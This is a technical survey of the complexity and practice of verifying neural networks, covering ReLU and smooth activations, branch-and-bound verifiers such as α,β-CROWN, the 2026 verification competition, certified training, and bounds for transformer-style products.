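A network that can add and multiply can express any polynomial. Wurm proved that, for every non-linear polynomial activation function, checking networks is exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This problem is called the existential theory of the reals.

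An activation pattern no longer serves as evidence here, since fixing it does not make the network linear. A solution may be irrational, like the solution of $x^2 = 2$. It may also be very large, since squaring 2 thirty times in a row gives a number with more than 300 million digits. These problems are at least as hard as those in NP, and an algorithm can solve them with a polynomial amount of memory, but no one has proved that these problems are strictly harder than those in NP.

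Sigmoid and tanh contain the exponential function, and it is unclear whether any algorithm can always determine whether a network that uses them satisfies a given property. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can always determine whether a statement about real numbers is true if the statement uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. He then asked whether this remains so when the exponential function is added. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proved that this question is equivalent to asking whether an algorithm can always verify networks that use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the logarithmic ReLU, $\ln(\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+1)$.

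The logarithm shows how such a network can express so much. For numbers of at least 1, $z = xy$ holds exactly when $\ln z = \ln x + \ln y$, so logarithms and sums are enough to state that one number is the product of two others. The logarithm also gives the exponential function, because $y = \ln x$ is equivalent to $x = e^y$.

The theory in Tarski's problem is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about the algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials, is true. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) applied this result to sigmoid networks. It also proved, without the conjecture, that the problem is decidable for networks with one hidden layer if certain exponentials of the biases and input limits are rational. This covers few real cases, because computers store biases as rational numbers and $e$ raised to a nonzero rational power is irrational. As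 recently as November 2026, *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm) stated that exact verification of smooth networks rests on "contested hypotheses".

### What a small tolerance changes

Smooth functions are hard to check exactly when an output can reach the limit. If the limit is 2.5 and the largest output is 2.4999, a computer can calculate enough digits to show that the output is below the limit. But if the largest output is exactly 2.5, no number of digits is enough to tell whether it is at the limit or slightly above or below it. Engineers rarely care about a difference that small, so it is reasonable to ask for less than an exact answer.

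Bournez and colleagues allow a tolerance $\delta$. The verifier must answer "yes" if some allowed input brings the output within $\delta$ of the forbidden set, and "no" if every output stays more than $2\delta$ away from it. Either answer is acceptable if the closest output falls between these two distances. Suppose that outputs of 2.5 and above are forbidden in the two-neuron network and $\delta$ is 0.1. The largest output is 2, which is 0.5 away from the forbidden set, so the verifier must answer "no". If the forbidden set began at 2.15, the distance would be 0.15 and either answer would be acceptable.

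With this tolerance, the problem is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and the other common smooth functions, even in networks with six neurons per layer. Isac and colleagues cite a similar result for approximating a network's largest output. Smooth networks are then in the same complexity class as ReLU networks, and checking them is no longer tied to an unsolved problem in logic. A "yes" may be a false alarm, but only when an output comes close to the limit.

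### What finite precision changes

Real computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits, so a network that runs on one has finitely many possible inputs. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that verification is still NP-complete for a ReLU network already stored in such a format. The problem is in NP because a computer can check a proposed counterexample by running the network. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the activation function, so it should also apply to a sigmoid that the computer can evaluate quickly. Tarski's problem therefore concerns the network's equations over the real numbers and has little bearing on deployed software.

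An earlier paper by Henzinger and colleagues gave many readers the impression that finite precision makes verification harder, moving it from NP to PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase to the specifications, which referred to individual bits instead of using linear inequalities. Their own results suggest that the increase also requires a variable number of bits. With specifications about bits, the problem remains NP-complete if the network is already stored in its final format. It becomes PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers when the number of bits is part of the input and has no limit, because a short input can then specify very long numbers. For general floating-point numbers, the exact class was still open in May 2026. These differences matter little for a chip that always uses 16 or 32 bits.

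Finite precision can even make a problem hard without any activation function. If each input must be 0 or 1, linear conditions such as $a+b+c \ge 1$ can express the clauses of a 3-SAT formula, and no ReLU is needed to rule out fractions. The same restriction to whole numbers separates integer programming, which is NP-complete, from linear programming, which can be solved in polynomial time. The difficulty comes from having to make many either-or choices that depend on one another, and both integer inputs and ReLUs can create such choices.

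### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-completeness describes the worst case. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, yet modern solvers routinely handle chip-design formulas with thousands of variables by exploiting their structure. Trained networks might also be easier to verify than the worst case. VeriStable's success on all the aircraft problems, despite the 300 ReLUs in every network, suggests that they are.

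The worst case does not depend on perfectly tuned weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) describes a result by Soltanalian for ReLU networks in which random noise perturbs every weight and bias. Even with this noise, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. But the noise is added to networks that an adversary has designed to be hard, so we can infer little from the result about how long verification typically takes for networks trained to steer aircraft or read digits. That has to be measured.

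In an experiment by Ivanov and colleagues, smoother functions did not always take longer to analyze. They trained sigmoid networks of increasing size to drive an underpowered car up a hill, and computed the range of outputs in two ways. One method replaced each sigmoid with straight pieces and used a mixed-integer solver. Their own method, Verisig, uses the fact that a sigmoid solves a simple differential equation, and passes the network to a tool that tracks the solutions of such equations. The mixed-integer method was faster on small and shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's grew linearly. Both methods approximate, so the experiment doesn't test exact checking, but it shows that cutting a smooth curve into straight pieces can take more computation than working with the curve, since every piece adds another either-or choice.

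### Why ordinary programs seem easier

Ordinary programs are also non-linear, since they multiply variables and branch on the results. Verifying programs in general is harder than verifying ReLU networks because programs can contain loops, which make the problem undecidable (no algorithm can settle every case).

Bournez and colleagues show how much the loops matter. They take a ReLU network with four neurons per layer and feed its output back in as its next input, as happens when a network repeatedly controls the same machine. The question is whether the system ever reaches a forbidden state:

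| Limit on the number of repetitions | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Written as a row of tally marks | NP-complete |
| Written as an ordinary number | NEXP-complete (every algorithm needs more than polynomial time) |
| No limit | Undecidable |

All three rows use the same activation function. Writing the step limit in tally marks matters because the limit then cannot be much larger than the length of the problem's description, whereas a 30-digit number can allow more steps than any computer could simulate.

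Engineers nevertheless verify programs with millions of lines. One plausible explanation is that people write programs in modules, state what each module guarantees, and keep most parts independent of one another, while trained networks lack all three features. The three parts of this explanation are not equally well supported.

Modules alone cannot be the explanation, because a network's layers are already modules. Each layer passes only its outputs to the next, so a verifier could check one layer at a time if it were given a property to prove about each. Programmers supply such properties as invariants, statements that hold at a certain point in the program on every run. For the two-neuron network, the useful invariant is the joint constraint $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$. Someone designing the network by hand could have written this invariant down, but training produces only weights. In Shmuel and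 Katz's experiment, Marabou solved many more robustness queries when a few such constraints were added automatically, which supports this part of the explanation.

Sparse connections don't guarantee that exact checking is easy. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-hard even when every neuron in a ReLU network has at most two inputs with non-zero weights. Sparsity may still help in typical cases. Cryptographic hash functions have long been hard to analyze with symbolic execution. People write them in neat modules with few branches, but the functions mix every bit of the input into every bit of the output. This suggests that dense dependencies are an obstacle even in human-written code.

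The comparison is also somewhat unfair because Astrée checks for overflows and similar errors, which mostly depend on a few variables near one line of code. A network's specification concerns its final output, which depends on nearly all the computation before it. Proving that a large program always computes the right answer is much harder than proving that it never overflows, and usually takes a lot of human work.

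### Uncertain weights

All these results assume that the weights are known, but weights can change after training. Radiation or an attacker can flip a bit in memory, and analog chips reproduce weights only approximately. In September 2026, Wurm proved that if the weights can vary, verification is complete for the existential theory of the reals even for affine networks. This remains true when each weight can vary only within a very narrow interval.

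This is because weights multiply one another. In a chain of two neurons without activation functions, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and an input of 1, the output is $w_1w_2$. If both weights are known, this is a single number. If each can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1, the output lies between 0.81 and 1.21, and the condition "the output is exactly 1" describes a curve instead of a straight line. A larger network can combine many such conditions into an arbitrary system of polynomial equations.

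Non-linearity can come from the choice of unknowns as well as from activation functions. In ordinary verification, the inputs are the unknowns, and the network multiplies them only by constants. If the weights are also unknown, even the simplest network multiplies unknowns by each other.

The difficulty of exact checking also depends on the property being checked. Wurm considers backdoors in ordinary ReLU networks with fixed weights. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, planted through the training data, that makes the network misbehave on any input containing it. To find one, a verifier must decide whether some trigger works for all inputs, rather than whether a single bad input exists. When the trigger is made up of values from a limited set, this problem lies one level above NP in a standard hierarchy of computational difficulty. Wurm concludes that a polynomial number of robustness checks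 cannot replace the search unless the hierarchy collapses, which most experts consider unlikely.

### Separating non-linearity from size and input dimension

Large networks usually have more neurons, more layers and more inputs than small ones, so when a verifier is slow on a large network, it is hard to tell which of these is the cause. Theoretical results partly separate them. Sälzer and Lange show that if the number of ReLUs is bounded, the verification problem takes polynomial time, however many weights and inputs the network has. With 20 unstable neurons, for example, a verifier has to solve at most about a million linear problems. Size and input dimension therefore cannot make the running time grow exponentially without non-linearity.

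Non-linearity is not enough by itself either. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a flat boundary in the space of inputs. With $d$ inputs, $n$ such boundaries divide the space into at most

$$\binom{n}{0} + \binom{n}{1} + \dots + \binom{n}{d}$$

regions, and each region has its own activation pattern. For 300 neurons in one layer and two inputs, this gives 45,151 patterns. For five inputs, it gives about 20 billion, which is a lot but nowhere near $2^{300}$. The number is polynomial in $n$ as long as the number of inputs and layers stays fixed.

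*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, an earlier version of Sälzer and Lange's paper (2021), left open whether fixing a network's dimensions or structure would make reachability solvable in polynomial time. Bournez and colleagues partly answer this by showing that the problem is still NP-complete with four inputs and four neurons per layer if the number of layers can grow. Running time can therefore explode only when a network has many ReLUs and either many inputs or many layers.

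These results concern worst cases, and separating the causes in practice would take an experiment. Katz and colleagues came close to one when they tested the robustness of an aircraft network. Enlarging the input region lengthened a proof from seconds to hours, while the network and the number of inputs stayed the same. The larger region presumably made more neurons unstable, but they did not report how many, and it may also have brought the output closer to the limit.

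A better experiment would change one factor at a time. It could test size by adding neurons that are always on, which make the equations longer without creating any choices. It could test input dimension by holding some inputs constant and widening the range of the others until the number of unstable neurons is the same as before. It could test non-linearity by using leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a slope $s$ instead of turning them into zero. Raising $s$ from 0 to 1 gradually changes the ordinary ReLU into a straight line. The network would have to be retrained to the same accuracy for each slope.

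On the two-neuron network, the true maximum of $y$ is 2 for every slope $s$ from 0 to 1, but linear bounds give an upper limit of $3 - s$. At $s = 0$ the limit is 3, so a verifier has to split cases to prove that $y$ is at most 2.5. At $s = 0.9$ the limit is 2.1, which proves the same bound without splitting. Both versions belong to the same complexity class, because both activation functions have a bend. If running times on trained networks also fell steeply as the slope rose, while extra stable neurons and extra inputs made little difference, that would be good evidence that non-linearity is the main cause of long running times.

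## Whether combining bounds with case splitting gives both precision and scale

Linear bounds are too loose to prove that $y$ is at most 2.5 on the two-neuron network, and a full list of its activation patterns has four entries. Branch and bound uses bounds to avoid checking every pattern separately. It splits the problem into cases only when a bound is too loose, and when a bound settles a case, it drops that case and every activation pattern inside it. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats all the leading complete verifiers, including Marabou, as versions of this method. The strongest of them, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems in the main track of the 2026 competition. Its success depends on how early the bounds settle cases.

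### Three cases instead of four

α,β-CROWN works through a problem in this order:

1. Attack the network. If the attack finds a counterexample, stop.
2. Compute linear bounds. If they prove the rule, stop.
3. Pick an unstable neuron and split the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off.
4. Compute new bounds for each case and discard the cases in which they prove the rule.
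5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no cases remain, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

On the two-neuron network the attack fails, because the rule is true, and the rest of the run goes like this:

| Case | Upper bound on $y$ | Its largest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split yet | $x_1 + 2$ | 3 | too loose, split neuron 1 |
| Neuron 1 off | $\tfrac12(x_1 - x_2) + 1$ | 2 | proved |
| Neuron 1 on | $\tfrac32 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + 1$ | 3 | too loose, split neuron 2 |
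| Both on | $2x_1$ | 2 | proved |
| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | proved |

With neuron 1 off, $h_1$ is zero and the only remaining approximation is the sloping line for $h_2$, which is tight enough. With neuron 1 on, $h_1$ equals $x_1 + x_2$ exactly, but the line for $h_2$ still allows a total of 3 at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The second split removes that line. Reluplex needed the same three cases, but here each case takes a few additions instead of a linear solver call.

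A verifier can also split the input region, for example by halving the range of $x_1$. This suits networks with few inputs, such as the aircraft networks, which have five.

### Slopes, multipliers and graphics processors

In the tool's name, α stands for the adjustable slopes of the lower bounds, and β stands for multipliers that bring the constraint from each split into the bound calculation. In the case "neuron 1 off", for example, $x_1 + x_2$ is at most zero. Plain bound propagation ignores this constraint in its last step, when it sets each input separately to one end of its range.

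Suppose the network had another layer, and the bound in this case came out as $2x_1 + x_2$. Over the whole square that reaches 3, at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, but this point does not belong to the case. For any $\beta \ge 0$,

$$2x_1 + x_2 \;\le\; 2x_1 + x_2 - \beta\,(x_1 + x_2),$$

because the bracket is zero or negative throughout the case. With $\beta = 1$ the right-hand side is $x_1$, which is at most 1. That is the true maximum for the case.

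The verifier adjusts the slopes and multipliers by gradient steps, as training adjusts weights. Every permitted setting gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop whenever the bound is good enough. A linear solver could find the best setting, but far more slowly. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) compared the solver Gurobi with its own GPU routine on a closely related calculation. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round, even when limited to ten steps, while the GPU routine took 0.0028 seconds with similar accuracy.

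Graphics processors suit this work because all the cases share the same weights and differ only in which neurons the splits have fixed. A verifier can therefore compute bounds for thousands of cases at once. In one experiment on a very small network, α,β-CROWN processed 92 million cases in 99 seconds.

### Why better bounds do not replace splitting

Tighter bounds cannot fully replace splitting when each neuron is relaxed separately. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues solved the tightest convex relaxation of this kind exactly, using more than 22 years of processor time in total. The results were not much better than those of fast bound propagation, and a wide gap remained between what the relaxation could prove and what attacks could refute. Researchers call this limit the single-neuron convex barrier. In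 the two-neuron network, for example, the best single-neuron constraints still allow $y = 3$.

Constraints on several neurons, such as $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$ here, can overcome this barrier, but convex relaxations can still be inexact. When $x_1 = 0$, the two-neuron network outputs $y = |x_2|$. The inputs $x_2 = -1$ and $x_2 = 1$ both give $y = 1$, so any convex set that contains those two points must also contain their midpoint, where $x_2 = 0$ and $y = 1$. The network's actual output at $x_2 = 0$ is 0. A later layer that uses both $x_2$ and $y$ can inherit the error. Mao and colleagues later proved that even the best relaxations over a limited number of neurons and layers are inexact for some ReLU networks. Case splitting can restore exactness by dividing the input region into pieces.

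Constraints on several neurons are still useful inside branch and bound, because they let the verifier close cases earlier. α,β-CROWN adds them as cutting planes, which are linear constraints that exclude false behaviours but no true ones. One of its methods, GCP-CROWN, can take them from a mixed-integer solver, and another, BICCOS, derives them from cases that the verifier has already closed. For example, if the verifier has ruled out "neuron 1 on, neuron 5 off", it can add the constraint $a_1 \le a_5$ to every remaining case, where $a_i$ is 1 if neuron $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. NeuralSAT learns rules with the same content, but a linear inequality can also tighten a bound before either neuron has been split.

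### Clip-and-Verify

When a bound fails on a whole region, it may still succeed on part of it. On the two-neuron network, the first bound was $y \le x_1 + 2$. This already proves the rule wherever $x_1$ is at most 0.5, which is three-quarters of the square. The verifier can throw that part away and compute new bounds for the strip where $x_1$ lies between 0.5 and 1. There both sums lie between −0.5 and 2, so the upper line for each ReLU becomes $0.8z + 0.4$, and

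$$y \;\le\; 0.8(x_1 + x_2) + 0.8(x_1 - x_2) + 0.8 \;=\; 1.6x_1 + 0.8 \;\le\; 2.4.$$

The rule is proved after two rounds of bounds, without splitting a neuron.

Clip-and-Verify, which joined α,β-CROWN for the 2025 competition, does this systematically. Suppose the part of the region still to be checked satisfies $a \cdot x + c \le 0$, and each input $x_j$ lies within $\epsilon_j$ of a centre $\hat{x}_j$. If $a_i$ is positive, then

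$$x_i \;\le\; \frac{-c - \sum_{j \ne i}\big(a_j\hat{x}_j - |a_j|\epsilon_j\big)}{a_i}.$$

In the sum, every other input is at the end of its range that leaves $x_i$ the most room. If $a_i$ is negative, the same expression gives a lower limit. This "relaxed" clipping takes little compute, but it can only shrink a box to a smaller box. In the case "neuron 1 off", the constraint $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ cuts the square along its diagonal, and no smaller box contains the half that remains. "Complete" clipping keeps the diagonal cut and uses multipliers to tighten the limits on selected neurons directly, which takes more computation per case.

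Zhou and colleagues counted the cases that each version needed to prove the same kinds of property:

| Problems | No clipping | Relaxed | Complete | Time, relaxed | Time, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million | 98 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 150 s | 169 s |
| Networks in computer systems | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

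The relaxed version here also clips after each split instead of before it, which lets the two halves shrink separately. On the drone controller, complete clipping removed 96% of the cases but was only 14% faster than relaxed clipping. In the last row, complete clipping took more than twice as long, because removing a few extra cases saved less time than the extra work on all the others added.

The benefit is clearer on very hard problems, such as proving that a controller keeps a simulated drone stable from a large range of starting states. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN ran out of time after three days. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours and complete clipping in 22, after more than a billion cases. For an even larger range, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

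On image classifiers, the improvements add up to more proofs. This table gives the share of test images that each version proved robust, with the share that attacks had not already refuted as the upper limit:

| Network | Splitting alone | With BICCOS cuts | With cuts and clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 47.0% | 51.0% | 51.5% | 65.0% |
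| Photographs, 100 classes | 59.5% | 60.5% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 67.5% | 69.0% | 72.0% | 78.5% |

The verifier decides nearly all the images for the digit network, but it leaves 13.5% undecided for the first photograph network, even with every technique switched on.

### Choosing which neuron to split

A poor early split doubles the work because neither half is easier to verify than the original problem. α,β-CROWN's standard method ranks the unstable neurons by a quick estimate, tries splitting the top few, and keeps the split that improves the bounds most. Davis and colleagues looked one level further ahead for the first five rounds of splitting, when a bad choice adds the most work.

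In their version for Marabou, a split that fixes $a$ other neurons in one case and $b$ in the other scores

$$\frac{a \times b}{a + b + 1}.$$

The formula gives a score of about 0.8 to a split that fixes nine neurons on one side and one on the other, and 2.3 to a split that fixes five on each side. The second split gets the better score because, in the first, the side with only one fixed neuron is almost as hard as the original problem.

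Looking ahead made α,β-CROWN 15–24% faster, on average, on properties that it could prove only by splitting, but α,β-CROWN solved just two more problems across six networks. Marabou gained more on one benchmark, where it solved 47 of 235 problems instead of 30. α,β-CROWN's existing method already looks one step ahead, which probably explains why a second step added so little.

### What the 2026 competition measured

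Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. The regular track had 24 benchmarks, each chosen by at least half of the participants, with 3,373 problems in all. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points and the others receive a proportion of that, so a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,080. Tools get no extra points for finishing faster than the time limit requires.

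These are the raw counts for six of the tools:

| Tool | Main approach | Benchmarks | Reported proofs | Counterexamples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | bounds and splitting | all | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | bounds and splitting | all | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | bounds and splitting | all | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | bounds, splitting and learned rules | 22 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
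| SuperSimple | attack, then bounds | 17 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |
| SobolBox | sampling and optimisation | 11 | 204 | 355 | 559 |

SuperSimple, which never splits, found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Splitting therefore matters mostly for proofs. Part of the gap comes from the seven benchmarks missing from SuperSimple's count, but the pattern also holds where both tools took part. On the benchmark of photographs with 100 classes, each tool found 33 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties and SuperSimple proved none. The benchmark's proposers had removed every problem that basic bounds could prove, which put a tool that never splits at a disadvantage. By contrast, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 problems about malware classifiers, so this benchmark is no longer much use for comparing the best tools.

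SobolBox treats the network as a black box. It samples inputs evenly, uses optimisation to push the most extreme outputs further, and reports a property as true if the resulting output range contains no violation, which does not prove the property. It works well with few inputs. It agreed with the other tools on all 32 problems in a benchmark with two inputs and all 60 in one with four. With 30 inputs, it found 203 of the 662 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found.

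Kaulen and colleagues report that NeuralSAT came second in 2025, and it came fourth in 2026. On the aircraft networks, it settled 183 of the 186 problems, while α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT settled all 186. α,β-CROWN took a few seconds or less on most of these problems, on networks where Reluplex had run for days.

Vibecheck nearly won, equalling α,β-CROWN's score on 13 benchmarks and beating it on two. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer solving, adjustable slopes and a splitting procedure for graphics processors that they call "maybe new". Vibecheck could draw on years of published research, so its result is stronger evidence about how fast an AI agent can build a good verifier than about any new method of verification.

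The competition also included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables each. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and a newer tool called Bright solved all of them, and α,β-CROWN typically took less than a second. So the construction that proves verification NP-complete does not by itself produce hard problems.

A score of 94% partly reflects which problems people chose to enter. Proposers want problems that at least some tools can solve within a few minutes, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 benchmarks. One sentence-classification benchmark, with a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, supplied almost a third of the problems, and the top two tools solved all of them.

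### Training networks that are easier to prove

Certified training changes the network to make it easier to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the correct class scores highest on each training picture. Certified training instead computes bounds on the scores over all small changes to the picture, and adjusts the weights so that the correct class scores highest even in the worst case those bounds allow. Simple bounds are then tight for the trained network, which usually has fewer unstable neurons.

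The cost is ordinary accuracy, because the training penalises weights for looseness in the bounds as well as for real mistakes. Current methods soften the penalty. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises a weighted sum of two losses,

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{bounds}},$$

where the first comes from attacked pictures and the second from interval bounds. A small $\alpha$ (unrelated to the slopes above) keeps more accuracy but leaves the verifier more work.

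One of the 2026 benchmarks grew out of a study of six networks trained this way. On small colour photographs in ten classes, a seven-layer network had an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0% when each colour value could change by up to 2/255. When the allowed change rose to 8/255, ordinary accuracy fell below 58% and certified accuracy to about 35%. Networks without such training are often larger and routinely classify more than 90% of these photographs correctly, but attacks of this size fool them on almost every picture.

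The study ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Only 5% of them (2,994) timed out, but those took almost 35 days of computing, even though the networks had been trained to be easy to verify. The wider version of the seven-layer network had higher accuracy (85.4%) but lower certified accuracy (60.3%) than the narrower one, and more of its queries timed out (14.3% compared with 6.6%). If every query that timed out were robust, certified accuracy would be 74.6% for the wider network and 72.6% for the narrower one, so it is unclear which is more robust.

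The competition organisers used 60 of these queries, deliberately including many slow ones. α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples but no proofs.

### Why parameter counts mislead

People often describe progress in verification by the size of the largest network that a tool has handled. The competition's results show how little this number says:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
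|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 | 1 of 45 |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 | 110 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

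PyRAT proved most of the properties of the largest network, a lattice network with only two inputs and mostly zero weights. It proved none of the 68 true properties of the smallest, a drone network whose problems cover such a large range of states that many neurons can switch on or off within it. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, whose layers reduce numbers to +1 or −1. The tools solved 36 problems on those networks, all by finding counterexamples.

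The number of unstable neurons can change the difficulty even when the function stays exactly the same. ReluSplitter, a tool from George Mason University, rewrites networks to make stable neurons unstable. If a neuron's sum $z$ always lies between 0.5 and 2, its ReLU is stable and returns $z$, but one can also write

$$z = 1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - z),$$

which gives the same output through two unstable neurons. At $z = 0.5$, the usual linear upper bound on this expression is 1, twice the true value. The rewritten network has a few more parameters and computes the same outputs, yet a verifier may have to split neurons that needed no attention before.

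The photograph classifier VGG16 is the best test of whether size matters by itself, because all 18 problems use the same network. Some let only one pixel change, and others let every colour value change. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the properties in 9 to 26 seconds each. The other three took between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds, about a hundred times as long as the quickest.

The fast results are less surprising given how few neurons a small disturbance can switch on or off. VGG16's first layer applies 64 filters to each three-by-three grid of pixels. Each pixel falls in nine of these grids, so changing one pixel affects only 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. The rest stay constant and need no bounds. More neurons vary in later layers, but a small disturbance will leave most of them always on or always off. Vibecheck proved one of the three slow properties, in 1,059 seconds, while PyRAT and NeuralSAT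 proved none of them.

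## Whether the methods carry over to smooth activations and transformers

Splitting works on ReLU networks such as VGG16 because fixing a ReLU as on or off makes it exactly linear. The sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, is an S-shaped curve that bends on every interval, so splitting it gives shorter pieces that are closer to linear but never exactly linear. The same is true of GELU, a smoothed ReLU common in transformers, and of products of two variables, which transformers compute in huge numbers.

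It is an open question whether exact checks on smooth networks are always possible. Allowing a small tolerance avoids this question, so the practical concern is the number of splits a proof takes.

### Tangents and chords

Where a curve bends downwards, as the sigmoid does to the right of zero, the chord between two points lies below the curve and every tangent lies above it. Where it bends upwards, as the sigmoid does to the left of zero, the chord lies above the curve and the tangents lie below it. A chord and a tangent therefore give linear bounds on the sigmoid over any interval on one side of zero.

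If the interval includes zero, the upper bound can be a line from the curve's left end that is tangent to the curve on its right half. A tangent at any point further right also works. If the interval ends before the point of tangency, the chord is the upper bound. The lower bound is the mirror image. GELU needs more cases because it bends downwards below $-\sqrt2$, upwards between $-\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2$, and downwards again above $\sqrt2$.

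Suppose the two-neuron network has sigmoids in place of its ReLUs, so that $y = \sigma(x_1+x_2) + \sigma(x_1-x_2)$. Both sums still lie between −2 and 2. The line from the left end touches the sigmoid at about 0.917, which gives $\sigma(z) \le 0.5273 + 0.2041z$. Adding the two bounds cancels $x_2$, as it did with ReLUs:

| Method | Upper bound on $y$ |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.7616 |
| Line from the left end | 1.4627 |
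| Tangent at $z = 1$ | 1.4621 |
| Exact | 1.4621 |

Smooth activations are not always harder to verify than ReLUs. Linear bounds gave an upper bound of 3 instead of 2 on the ReLU version, but they can be exact on the sigmoid version without any splitting. The output is largest at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, where both sums equal 1, and a tangent can touch the sigmoid there. The upper line for a ReLU touches it only at the two ends of the input range. Verifiers can adjust the tangent points by gradient steps, as they do the slopes for ReLUs.

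### Where to split a curve

When the bounds are still too loose, the verifier has to split the interval into smaller ones. On a short interval, the largest gap between a smooth curve and its chord is roughly proportional to the square of the interval's width, so halving the interval reduces the gap to about a quarter.

The obvious place to split a ReLU is at zero, but a sigmoid has no obvious split point, and the midpoint of the input range can be a poor choice. If the input lies between −2 and 10, splitting at the midpoint, 4, leaves nearly all of the bend in the left half and makes the right half almost flat.

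GenBaB, which Zhouxing Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends branch and bound to general functions. Before verification starts, it takes each type of function and each of many possible intervals, and searches for the splitting point that leaves the least total space between the upper and lower bounds on the two pieces. It stores these points in a table and looks them up during verification.

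GenBaB also chooses which neuron to split by quickly estimating how much each split would help. The estimate uses linear bounds that the verifier already has, which express the output in terms of each intermediate neuron.

α,β-CROWN includes GenBaB, and one benchmark in the 2026 competition shows what the combination can do. The networks predict settings for an electric power grid, and the problems ask whether the predictions respect physical limits. According to Ladner and colleagues, they have 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and use sigmoids, squares, sines and cosines as well as ReLUs. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties and found counterexamples to six more. SuperSimple, which adjusts its bounds but never splits, proved 17. Better hardware and tuning probably explain part of the difference, but general splitting is clearly practical on networks of this kind.

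### The product of two variables

Attention multiplies one uncertain number by another. The standard bounds for a product are the McCormick bounds. For $q$ and $k$ between −1 and 1, they are

$$qk \le q-k+1, \qquad qk \le k-q+1, \qquad qk \ge q+k-1, \qquad qk \ge -q-k-1.$$

Each comes from multiplying two numbers that cannot be negative. The first, for example, is a rearrangement of $(1+q)(1-k) \ge 0$.

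At $q = k = 0$ the product is zero, but both upper bounds allow 1. This is the worst gap. In general it equals the width of one interval times the width of the other, divided by four, which here is $2 \times 2 / 4 = 1$. Splitting the square into equal smaller squares reduces it as follows:

| Number of boxes | Width of each side | Worst gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
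| 100 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

Cutting $q$ alone into 100 strips gives the same gap, since only the product of the two widths matters. A ReLU's gap disappears after one split, but a product needs 100 boxes to get within 0.01, and two independent products would need 10,000 combinations of boxes. A real verifier splits only where necessary, so these figures overstate the work, but they show why splitting alone is a poor way to handle attention.

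Bound propagation gives looser bounds because it can carry only one upper and one lower plane for each product. With the first upper bound alone, the worst gap is 4 instead of 1, occurring at $q = 1$, $k = -1$, where the bound is 3 and the product is −1. An influential 2020 method for transformers by Shi and colleagues always uses this plane.

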